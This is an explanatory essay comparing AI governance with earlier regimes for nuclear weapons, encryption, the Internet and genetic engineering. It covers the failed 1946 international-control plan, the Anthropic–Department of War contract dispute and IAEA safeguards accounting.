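# How governing AI differs from governing nuclear weapons, sanctions and other earlier technology regimes

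## What is compared, and what a historical comparison can show

AI governance consists of the laws, international agreements, technical standards and company practices that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. Most of it is only a few years old, so people who argue about what it should become draw on older cases, including the atomic bomb, trade embargoes, encryption, the Internet, genetic engineering and medicines.

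People who compare AI with earlier technologies draw opposite conclusions about how to govern it. In May 2023 OpenAI called for an international authority modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear material. The authority proposed in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) could inspect and audit any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power, test it against safety standards and restrict its release. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, repeated the idea at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, according to AFP's *OpenAI's Altman says world 'urgently' needs AI regulation* (2026). Matt Perault of the investment firm a16z argued in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025) that governments have long regulated technology by how people use it, and that the law punishes a person who hurts someone with a hammer without dictating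 how manufacturers make hammers.

No government could apply both rules to the same system, because one requires the developer to satisfy an inspector before anything has gone wrong, while the other leaves the developer alone until someone does harm. For weaker systems, the two positions are closer than they appear. OpenAI wanted no licences or audits below its threshold because it considered the risks of 2023's AI comparable to those of other Internet technologies. Part of the disagreement over precedents is therefore about which AI systems each side has in mind.

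### Frontier models

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, uses the term general-purpose AI for models and systems that can perform a variety of tasks instead of one specific function. A frontier model is one of the most capable of these at a given time, so which models count as frontier models changes as the technology improves.

Such a model is a neural network, made of many layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights, and a trained model consists of them. A developer sets the weights by running very large amounts of text, images or computer code through the network. A language model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text, and after each error an algorithm adjusts the weights a little. In a later stage called post-training, the developer uses examples and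 feedback to make the model follow instructions, work through problems in steps and refuse certain requests. Nobody writes the model's abilities by hand, and new ones sometimes appear unpredictably. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in real-world use.

All this takes compute, meaning computing power and the specialised chips that supply it. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which keeps the number of builders small. Most are private companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China. Since early 2025, more of the improvement has come from post-training and from extra computation while the model answers, and less from making models larger. A rule based only on the compute used for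 initial training will miss some of that progress.

Developers release models in two main ways. Many keep the weights on their own servers and give customers access through an app or a programming interface, so they can watch for abuse, change the model or withdraw it. Others publish the weights, which lets anyone download the model and alter it, and the developer cannot recall it. Users can also remove the safeguards of an open-weight model more easily and run it where nobody is monitoring. A frontier model costs as much to create as a large industrial project, but very little to copy once its weights are public. It differs in this from nuclear weapons, which are expensive both to design and to copy, and from encryption software, which is cheap both to design and to copy.

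### The instruments of control

Governments have fairly few tools for dealing with a dangerous technology. Under state ownership, the government itself holds the technology or its essential material. A treaty binds the states that join it to do or refrain from something, and inspection lets outsiders check that they comply. Export controls forbid sellers to send listed goods, software or knowledge to certain buyers without permission. A licence is permission to build, sell or operate something. Sanctions impose economic penalties on a state, firm or person to change or punish their conduct. Liability makes whoever caused a harm pay for it.

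The tools differ in when they take effect. Licences and export controls apply before any harm occurs (*ex ante*), so the duty exists even if nothing ever goes wrong. Liability applies after harm (*ex post*), and sanctions usually follow a breach. Perault's position relies on rules that apply after harm. In its general form, it would let firms build and release AI freely, and the state would act only when someone misuses it.

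It is hard to decide when to regulate AI because evidence of its effects arrives late. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this the "evidence dilemma": policymakers may choose useless or harmful measures if they act early, but may leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence. David Collingridge, a British scholar, described the same problem for technology in general in 1980. People can easily change a technology's design while it is new, but they cannot yet see its effects, and by the time the effects are plain, the design is hard to change.

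### What researchers have taken from the nuclear case

Scholars of AI governance have studied nuclear technology more thoroughly than any other precedent. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University reviewed 43 works that use this precedent. She searched two academic databases, a preprint archive and the open web for English-language articles and policy papers, then checked their reference lists for more. She selected works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, which she defined to include Cold War arms races. She excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, made no recommendations for AI, or only proposed extending existing law to particular uses such as AI-enabled weapons.

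The 43 works Hatz reviews address four problem areas. Some discuss the years around 1945, when scientists and statesmen first argued over secrecy and international control. Others use deterrence theory to analyse rivalry between states. Works on international institutions and agreements examine the IAEA and arms control treaties, and mostly stress how hard these would be to copy. Works on domestic safety regulation examine the oversight of nuclear power stations, often alongside that of aviation and medicines, and Hatz finds these works fairly optimistic.

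Critics of the nuclear analogy object that AI is software, that private firms lead its development, that it changes fast and that governments disagree about its dangers. Hatz accepts these differences but replies that much of the literature does not depend on close similarity. Some of it borrows concepts from the nuclear case. Hendrycks and co-authors reworked mutual assured destruction into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a situation in which no state dares to race for dominance because its rivals could attack the infrastructure its AI depends on. Stafford and co-authors combined models of an arms race and a patent race and found that spending on safety can raise the overall risk, because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.

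The history also provides warnings. Toby Ord studied the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bomb, and noted that Soviet spies got through its security. He concluded that AI developers should not postpone safety work in the hope that secrecy will preserve their lead. History can also widen the range of options people are willing to discuss. After 1945, officials seriously considered giving an international body a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities, and some scholars now cite that episode when proposing equally ambitious measures for AI.

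Hatz's argument holds, but it supports studying nuclear history more than adopting nuclear-style policy for AI. Her sample included only works that drew lessons from the nuclear domain, so it was always likely to contain lessons. The postwar plans show that serious people once entertained a radical idea, and most of those plans failed. Hatz distinguishes these uses of history from transferring a policy directly, which does require the two technologies to be alike. Someone who wants inspectors for AI because inspectors have had some success with uranium still has to show that the technologies are alike.

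### RAND's comparison of four technologies

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) compares generative AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption products and genetic engineering. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, chose these four because influential people were already proposing their regimes as models for AI, and because they differ considerably from one another. For each, he wrote a short history, listed similarities to and differences from AI, and examined three themes: agreement on norms, the control of physical versus non-physical things, and relations between government and private actors. He also rated the technologies on characteristics relevant to governance.

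| Technology | Dangerous to safety or security | Dual-use (civilian and military) | Hard for newcomers to develop | Physical parts a government can control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The Internet | No | Yes | Less so over time | Yes |
| Encryption products | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Genetic engineering | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Some of these ratings depend on the date and definition chosen. Vermeer judged the Internet by the dangers people saw when it began, and genetic engineering by the policies of the mid-1970s, excluding biological weapons.

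He finds that governance generally lasted where the people involved kept agreeing on norms and weakened where they stopped, and that controls on physical things worked far better than controls on knowledge or software. He does not rate AI itself, because he expects the answer to vary with the kind of AI. If AI is dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on things that inspectors can monitor, parts of the nuclear regime may suit it. If it poses minimal risks, the Internet is the better guide. If it is dangerous but easy to build, he prefers the approach taken to genetic engineering, in which scientists and trusted public bodies worked out shared rules, and he advises caution about repeating the controls on encryption. More than one of these descriptions can be true at once, because training a frontier model is very expensive but a person with modest means can run and modify a capable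 open-weight one.

Vermeer defines a failure of governance as an adverse outcome that results from a breach of existing controls. This definition suits nuclear technology and gene editing, but it works poorly for a technology that governments left largely alone, because a technology with few controls can cause harm without breaching any.

### Six features that decide whether a regime can transfer

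Vermeer's characteristics and the objections Hatz collected suggest that six features matter most when someone proposes applying one technology's regime to another.

Governments can count, guard and withhold a scarce physical input. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, and frontier AI models require advanced chips, which come from a concentrated supply chain. A narrow stage of supply like this is called a chokepoint. But chips are harder to detect than radioactive material, and controlling them does nothing about a model whose weights are already public.

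It also matters whether outsiders can detect a breach. Seismometers can register a nuclear explosion from far away, but an AI training run takes place inside a data centre that may look like any other. Verification, meaning outside checks on whether a party keeps to a rule, is a dominant theme in the work on international agreements that Hatz reviewed. Baker, whose work is part of that review, thinks verification for AI could become no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have handled before, if states concentrate on chips and prepare the methods in advance.

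How much a government can achieve by giving orders depends partly on who builds the technology. The US government built the first atomic bombs, and until the 1970s it was almost the only maker and user of encryption products in the country. Private companies hold much of the expertise in AI, so a government must persuade, pay or compel them.

A technology is easier to regulate when its harmful uses can be separated from its good ones. AI is dual-use and general-purpose, used across most of the economy, as electricity is. The skill that lets a model write working software also helps it write malware. Banning the underlying ability would therefore sacrifice large benefits, and a ban on the harmful use alone is hard to enforce in advance.

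International regimes depend on whether the major powers agree about the danger. Ivonne A-Baki, a candidate for UN secretary-general, told AFP in September 2026 that governments should regulate AI like nuclear weapons and that the United States and China needed to reach an agreement (*Kandidatė į JT vadoves*, Lrytas, 2026). Two months later the current secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year (*UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, Euronews, 2026). The United States had endorsed a declaration at the New Delhi summit that refers to voluntary frameworks, but Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes an administration that rejects binding international rules and new governance bodies.

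The sixth feature is whether anyone can undo the harm or pay for it. Fraud is one of the harms Perault has in mind, and courts can order a fraudster to compensate the victims. Altman's example in New Delhi was freely available biological models that could help people create new pathogens. A court could not undo the spread of a pathogen by awarding damages, and the person responsible might be impossible to find or unable to pay.

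### The limits of reasoning from precedent

Nobody can rerun the history of these technologies under different rules. President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever acquired them, which Vermeer counts as a success for governance. But Kennedy's figure was a guess, and no one can observe a world without the 1968 non-proliferation treaty. The expense of nuclear weapons, or the protection of a nuclear-armed ally, may explain part of the gap.

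Nuclear technology has all four characteristics that Vermeer rates, so its history alone cannot show which of them its regime depended on. Adding other technologies helps only a little, because they differ in more ways than there are technologies to compare. The surviving record may also be biased, as Zaidi and Dafoe acknowledged in their study of the postwar plans for international control. AI also keeps changing, and Hatz suggests that the most relevant comparison may shift faster than researchers can publish. Early studies in her sample concentrated on the 1940s, and later ones on inspections and treaties.

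Advocates also choose their precedents. Perault cites computers, Internet protocols and hammers, and leaves out nuclear reactors and new medicines, which American law requires regulators to approve before use. OpenAI's examples of comparable dangers were nuclear energy and synthetic biology. Both lists are accurate as far as they go, but either one alone would give a reader the wrong idea of how governments usually behave. How well a precedent applies to AI depends on whether AI shares the feature that explains how the earlier technology was governed. If hammers need no licence because the damage one person can do with them is small and local, they are a poor guide to a model that could help someone make a pathogen. Similarly, the record of uranium inspections offers little support for a plan to inspect software if inspectors can keep track of uranium because it is scarce and radioactive.

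## The atomic bomb: state ownership and the failed plan for international control

Few technologies have come under state control as completely as nuclear energy did in the United States in the 1940s. The government built the first bombs with public money. Congress then made fissile material and much of the science state property, and in 1946 American diplomats offered to hand control to an international body if certain conditions were met. The offer failed, but people who want governments to take charge of advanced AI still cite the wartime project.

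### The Manhattan Project and the Atomic Energy Act

President Franklin Roosevelt approved a full effort to build an atomic bomb in late 1941, and the US Army took charge of it the next year under the name Manhattan Project. By the end of 1945 it had cost about $2 billion, and at its height it employed around 125,000 people. Most of the money went to huge plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, which produced enriched uranium and plutonium, fissile materials that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. The laboratory at Los Alamos, where physicists designed the weapon, received a small share.

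Private companies did much of the work. The chemical company DuPont built and ran Hanford for a profit of one dollar. But the government paid the bills, owned the plants and was the only customer.

Secrecy extended to basic science. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory, officials concealed even the discovery of plutonium, and the Congolese mine that supplied the richest uranium ore disappeared from maps. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who were in charge of wartime science, did not expect secrecy to protect the American lead for long. In September 1944 they advised that other countries could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

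Congress spent most of a year deciding who should control the technology in peacetime. It rejected a bill that the military favoured and passed a rival one from Senator Brien McMahon, which President Harry Truman signed as the Atomic Energy Act in August 1946. The Act set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which owned all fissile material in the country, no matter who had produced it, and nearly all the plants that could make it. Mines stayed privately owned, but a miner needed a licence to pass on uranium ore. Inventors could no longer patent anything useful only for making fissile material or weapons.

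The Act also gave the government control over knowledge. Information about making atomic weapons, producing fissile material or using it to generate power counted as "restricted data" until the Commission released it. This applied to a private scientist's own ideas as well as to government documents, so lawyers describe such information as "born secret". Anyone who disclosed it with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty. Congress relaxed the monopoly in 1954, when it let private firms own reactors under licence.

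### An international owner for uranium

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and open talks before an arms race began. Neither took his advice, but in December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy, and the State Department needed a proposal for it. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, led a committee that asked a group of experts for a plan. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, was the plan's main author.

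The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 argued that inspection alone would fail. If nations kept their own uranium mines and enrichment plants and only promised not to make bombs, inspectors would have to tell peaceful work from preparation for war in plants that looked much the same either way. The report therefore proposed taking the dangerous activities out of national hands. A state that opened its own enrichment plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever it said about its purpose.

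The new owner would be an Atomic Development Authority under the UN, whose powers Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) describe in *International Control of Powerful Technology*. It would own all mining, refining and production of fissile raw materials, and take over Oak Ridge and Hanford. It would run its own reactors and laboratories and study both the military and the peaceful uses of atomic energy, because its staff could not recognise a new threat unless they worked at the forefront of the field. Nations could still run power stations under its licence and inspection. The Authority would supply them with "denatured" fuel, which the experts wrongly believed could not be turned into a bomb.

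The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so no country would start far ahead of the others if the system collapsed and each government seized the plants on its soil. The United States would hand over its material, plants and bombs in phases and keep its own programme running until the Authority existed.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal. On 14 June 1946, Baruch told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005, Carnegie Endowment). Under his changes to the plan, private industry would do the mining and refining, and the Authority would own or manage only activities "potentially dangerous to world security". Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment.

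Baruch also set an order of events that favoured the United States. The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the Americans would start to destroy their bombs only after the system was in place. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto". The United States would give up little in the early stages and could abandon the process partway through with little loss, after the Soviet Union had already disclosed information it could not take back.

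Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. All states would renounce atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months of a treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own law, and the Security Council veto would stay. Since only the United States had any bombs, it would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

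The delegates argued hardest about the veto, although it probably mattered little. If a great power broke the agreement, the only real sanction would have been the threat of war, which a Security Council veto could not remove. In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Everyone understood that the abstentions amounted to a veto. The talks lapsed in 1949, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952. The number of nuclear bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

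### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe consider the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had several causes and removing any one of them would not have saved the plan. The American and Soviet governments had conflicting interests around the world, and their distrust of each other had been growing since early 1945. By the middle of 1946 the Truman administration had lost hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda purposes. The Soviet government also wanted propaganda, along with information about the American programme. Both countries kept developing weapons throughout the talks.

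Boudreaux and co-authors, whose study Hatz reviews, put more weight on the plan's terms. They argue that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to preserve American dominance. They add that rivals will also see an AI proposal as unfair if it locks in one country's lead. In their view, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did better because by then the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading.

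These explanations lead to different advice. If better terms could have won Soviet agreement, drafters of an AI treaty should concentrate on making it fair. If no terms could have won it in 1946, relations between the powers have to improve first. It is unclear which explanation is right, partly because historians know much less about Soviet decisions than about American ones. Summerscales reports that the Soviets were cautiously interested in the Acheson-Lilienthal version, which suggests that the terms mattered. But they were also secretly building a bomb with information from spies at Los Alamos, so they may mainly have wanted to gain time.

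Oppenheimer blamed both sides for the failure of international control. He wrote in 1948 that Soviet refusal to cooperate was an essential part of the reason but not all of it. He described Baruch's plan as "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement", and he thought American leaders should have approached their Soviet counterparts directly instead of relying on the UN. He also thought the Americans had contradicted themselves by recommending openness while guarding their own secrets.

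The plan might have run into trouble even with Soviet consent, because it relied on uranium being rare. By the 1950s uranium had turned out to be much more common than assumed, so an international body could no longer hope to own every mine. When governments founded the IAEA in 1957, they gave it the narrower job of overseeing nuclear activities that others owned. A plan to put AI under a single international owner would likewise depend on some essential input staying scarce.

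### AI grew up in private companies

Some American officials compare the development of AI to that of the atomic bomb. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire advanced AI, and in February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), which cites both examples, argues that such comparisons are pushing policy in the wrong direction.

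Congress could nationalise nuclear technology in 1946 without taking much from anyone, because the government had paid for the plants and nobody yet had a product to sell. AI is in nearly the opposite position, since much of the research is public and firms all over the world already use the results. Anthropic alone increased its annualised revenue from $9 billion to more than $20 billion between December 2025 and March 2026 (Derek Thompson, *What Is Anthropic Thinking?*, 2026). A government that took over such a company would have to compensate its owners, and then either run a commercial service that other businesses depend on or shut it down.

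### The case for state control, premise by premise

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for a government role in his 2024 memo *Situational Awareness*. He called it "an insane proposition" that Washington would let a San Francisco startup develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and compared this to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. With this comparison, he mainly questions whether a young company is competent to handle something so dangerous.

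Ben Thompson, who writes the business newsletter *Stratechery*, made a different argument in March 2026, which Gruber (2026) quotes at length. He starts from the premise that international law ultimately depends on power, and that a few weapons are strong enough to limit what even the United States can do. He observes that the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea, which has nuclear weapons. The history of the Cold War supports this premise well.

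He then assumes that AI is heading for the same class. He concedes that current models do not rival the American military, and relies on developers' predictions. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in January 2026 that selling advanced chips to China was a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. This is the weakest step in the argument because it bases action now on a forecast and a loose comparison. Horowitz and Kahn also object, in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, that a country either has the bomb or does not, while the strategic value of AI is a matter of degree. If they are right, there may be no clear point at which a model becomes something only a state may hold.

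Ben Thompson concludes from the assumption about AI's power that a company controlling such a technology would rival the state. In *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) explains why. A state that private forces can defeat cannot make laws or protect anyone, so states insist on a monopoly of force. Americans may own guns, but not tanks with working cannon or nuclear bombs. Smith argues that if AI becomes as powerful as a nuclear bomb, a company that keeps full control of it is in effect asking to own one.

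The last premise is that Amodei should not decide how the armed forces may use their tools, because the president is elected and Amodei is not. Ben Thompson concludes that unless Anthropic accepts a subordinate position, it must expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei.

The argument mixes a prediction with a justification. A government may have an incentive to destroy a company that defies it, but that does not make the act lawful or right. The premise that elected leaders should set defence policy also does not give the decision to the president alone. Gruber, who shares that premise, noted that Congress was absent from the affair. Congress established state ownership of fissile material by statute. Truman seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War without a statute authorising it, and the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he had no authority to do so.

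The conclusion also falls short of state ownership. A subordinate Anthropic would still belong to its shareholders, as DuPont did when it ran Hanford.

### Anthropic and the Department of War

Ben Thompson was writing about a dispute between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense). Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the department, ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, and two days later Anthropic refused.

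The government did more than cancel the contract. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Donald Trump and Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business.

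The department's main fear was that Claude might stop working when soldiers needed it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael cited Anthropic's ability to change the model's weights and guardrails, and an Anthropic executive's questions about a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports linked this episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Anthropic suggested that there had been a misunderstanding. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, defended the department's general position in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He wrote that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier that keeps control over lawful uses of an essential product creates uncertainty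 in military operations.

Anthropic replied that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. It also told the court that it had no back door or remote switch for turning Claude off.

Hegseth had used two different laws, so the case went to two courts, which disagreed. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin called the government's record "slim". On 27 August she set aside one designation as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's views on AI safety, and blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

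The appeals court was interpreting a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, for the majority, held that a supplier's motives do not matter under this definition. Anthropic's lack of a remote switch did not help its case either, because the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and the department cannot use old versions forever. The majority also found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

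Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the words around "manipulate" in the law include "sabotage", she concluded that Congress meant hidden, hostile acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of its own terms. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's demands or risk the same label.

The dispute continues. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. On 20 November Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had overturned three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018. For now the department may keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' work for it, while Lin's ruling protects the rest of Anthropic's business. Anthropic has not given way or come under new management, the two outcomes Ben Thompson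 described.

The appeals court's ruling lets a very large customer exclude a supplier, but it gives the state no claim to own AI. In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) thinks the department had every right to refuse Anthropic's terms, and says he would probably have refused them too in Hegseth's place. He imagines Elon Musk reserving the right to cut off the Starlink satellite service if Musk decided that Congress had not authorised a war, and no army could depend on such a supplier. But Patel objects that the government also tried to ruin the company. On that view, the broad ban on contractors was indefensible, while the exclusion from military systems was close to an ordinary purchasing decision. Henderson's warning complicates this, because a buyer that can label a supplier a security threat has more bargaining power than an ordinary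 customer.

### Patel and Clark on private control

Patel rejects the comparison with the bomb. He argues that a nuclear bomb does one thing, while AI resembles industrialisation, which changed the whole economy. The Industrial Revolution also produced terrible weapons, including chemical weapons, bombers and eventually the atomic bomb. Free societies banned or regulated those particular weapons and uses, but did not give the state a right to requisition any factory or destroy any manufacturer that refused its terms. Patel wants AI governed in the same way, with bans on destructive uses such as cyberattacks and laws against government abuses such as mass surveillance.

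The analogy is useful for explaining why a state should not own all of AI, but less useful for deciding what to do about the dangerous part. In 1946 the state could take over bomb-making and leave car-making alone because the two used different plants and materials. Nobody can separate the dangerous part of a dual-use frontier model from the rest in that way.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, addressed this problem when Derek Thompson asked him why private firms should build something they compare to nuclear weapons. Clark called AI a factory that makes cars, scooters, animals and nuclear weapons all at once. He said some of these products should belong only to government, and that a company should work with officials to remove the corresponding abilities from the AI it sells. Anthropic had worked for years with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for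 American warheads, to test its models for knowledge of nuclear technology.

This is a sensible way to handle nuclear weapons knowledge, because few customers need it. Removing a commercially valuable ability, such as finding flaws in software, would cost a developer far more. Clark's answer also leaves the company in charge of the factory. When Derek Thompson pressed him on that point, Clark described how firms and government could cooperate but didn't explain why the firms should be the owners.

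Patel agrees that private companies are not ideal guardians of superintelligence, but he sees no reason to think the Pentagon or the White House would be better. He fears that officials would abuse powers created in the name of safety.

He adds that the government did not need to coerce Anthropic, because about half a dozen competitors could have supplied it. Later events support him. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes records The Intercept obtained by suing, which show close ties between the military and OpenAI, Google and xAI, as well as Anthropic. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that, as of September, the department expected to finish moving all its classified AI work away from Anthropic by October. In 1945 the government would have had no other supplier if it had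 lost access to Oak Ridge and Hanford.

Competition weakens the case for seizing a company, but it also makes the company less able to prevent uses it objects to. Patel estimates that having an AI model examine a frame every ten seconds from each of America's 100 million surveillance cameras would cost about $30 billion a year, and he expects the price to fall tenfold each year. He thinks freely available models will be good enough for the task by 2028, even if Anthropic and its rivals refuse to help. He therefore looks to legislation rather than companies' consciences to prevent such uses.

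Patel says he would change his mind if one organisation alone could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, with a lead that nobody could close. He would not accept a private company in that position, so his disagreement with Ben Thompson is largely about how many firms will stay near the frontier.

### Launching a weapon and releasing a model

Rebecca Gibbons finds one part of the nuclear comparison useful. The president of the United States alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of a frontier AI company likewise personally decides to release a model that could eventually harm millions of people. She notes that a missile kills within half an hour, while a released model does damage later, when people use it for cyberattacks, biological weapons or large-scale fraud.

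Members of Congress have proposed laws to stop a president from deciding alone to use nuclear weapons first. In polls, most Americans say they are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority over these weapons, and some other nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to their use. Gibbons sees a similar worry about power being concentrated in the hands of AI company leaders.

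Gibbons's comparison is loose, because a chief executive answers to a board and the courts and can withdraw a model unless its weights are public, while a president cannot recall a missile. But it also raises a problem for those who want the state to take over AI. The Atomic Energy Act put the bombs in civilian custody and let the president direct their delivery to the armed forces, and the decision to use them has rested with one person ever since. If the government took over the frontier companies in the same way, a single president would make a choice that several competing executives make now.

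## Nuclear non-proliferation: inspecting uranium and inspecting computing

After the plan to put uranium under international ownership failed, governments kept their own nuclear plants and gradually let inspectors into them. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" have this arrangement in mind. Horowitz and Kahn note in AI Frontiers that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has held up the agency as an example. The inspectors have a fairly good record, but they owe much of it to the physical properties of uranium and plutonium, and AI shares only some of those properties.

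### The treaty's bargain

President Dwight Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of 1953. The agency promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert it to military use. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich writes in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that Eisenhower also wanted to make a risky technology respectable and to turn public attention from bombs to power stations.

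The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, gave the inspectors a much larger task. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and agree to IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they keep the right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five promise to negotiate towards disarmament.

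The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes to open their own plants to inspectors. Other countries feared that inspections would put their nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage, so the five volunteered to accept safeguards on their civilian plants. Nearly every country has since joined the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, North Korea left, and all four have nuclear weapons.

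### How inspectors keep count

Safeguards concentrate on uranium and plutonium. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that obtaining weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, while designing and assembling the device is comparatively simple. Both metals also give off radiation, which helps inspectors find and measure them.

The process begins with a declaration. Each state tells the agency where its nuclear plants are, hands over their floor plans and reports how much material each one holds. Operators divide a plant into areas and record what enters and leaves each one. At the end of a period, inspectors check a simple sum:

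opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

If a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships out 150 kg, it should hold 550 kg. If inspectors find only 541 kg, 9 kg are missing. That would alarm them because the agency's "significant quantity", its estimate of the plutonium needed for one bomb, is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, the figure is 25 kg of uranium-235, the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. Critics think a bomb could need only an eighth to a half as much.

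Accounting alone would not catch every theft. At a plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year, 8 kg is a thousandth of the total, and small measurement errors could hide it. Inspectors therefore put seals on containers to show whether anyone has opened them, and they install cameras in storage areas. If the seals are intact and the recordings show nobody touching the containers, the previous count still holds. Inspectors also compare the building with its floor plan and send samples to laboratories.

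Inspectors save effort by measuring a random sample of items. Suppose a state has removed material from 10 containers in a store of 100. An inspector who measures 20 of the 100 at random has a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one of the 10. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detection.

The agency carries out routine inspections every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon, and adds visits at random times. When the figures do not match, it asks for an explanation, counts again or requests wider access. If serious doubts remain, it can report the state to the UN Security Council. The treaty sets no penalty, so other governments decide what happens next. The agency's verification budget was about $150 million in 2022, less than the cost of building one leading AI model.

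### What the inspectors found and what they missed

No state has acquired nuclear weapons while party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Baker also found no attempt to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under full safeguards. But seven members pursued weapons: Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, South Korea, Syria and Yugoslavia. The more advanced programmes generally relied on secret facilities rather than on material stolen from inspected ones.

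Iraq came closest to succeeding unnoticed. It ran part of its programme in buildings next to the ones that inspectors visited, and outsiders discovered how far it had got only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The inspectors had done roughly what their agreements required, which was to check declared material. The negotiators had assumed that intelligence services would find and report any secret plant, and that most states could not build a complete set of facilities on their own. They also thought governments would never accept inspectors with wider powers. Rafael Grossi, who later became head of the agency, compared Iraq's importance for safeguards to Chernobyl's importance for safety.

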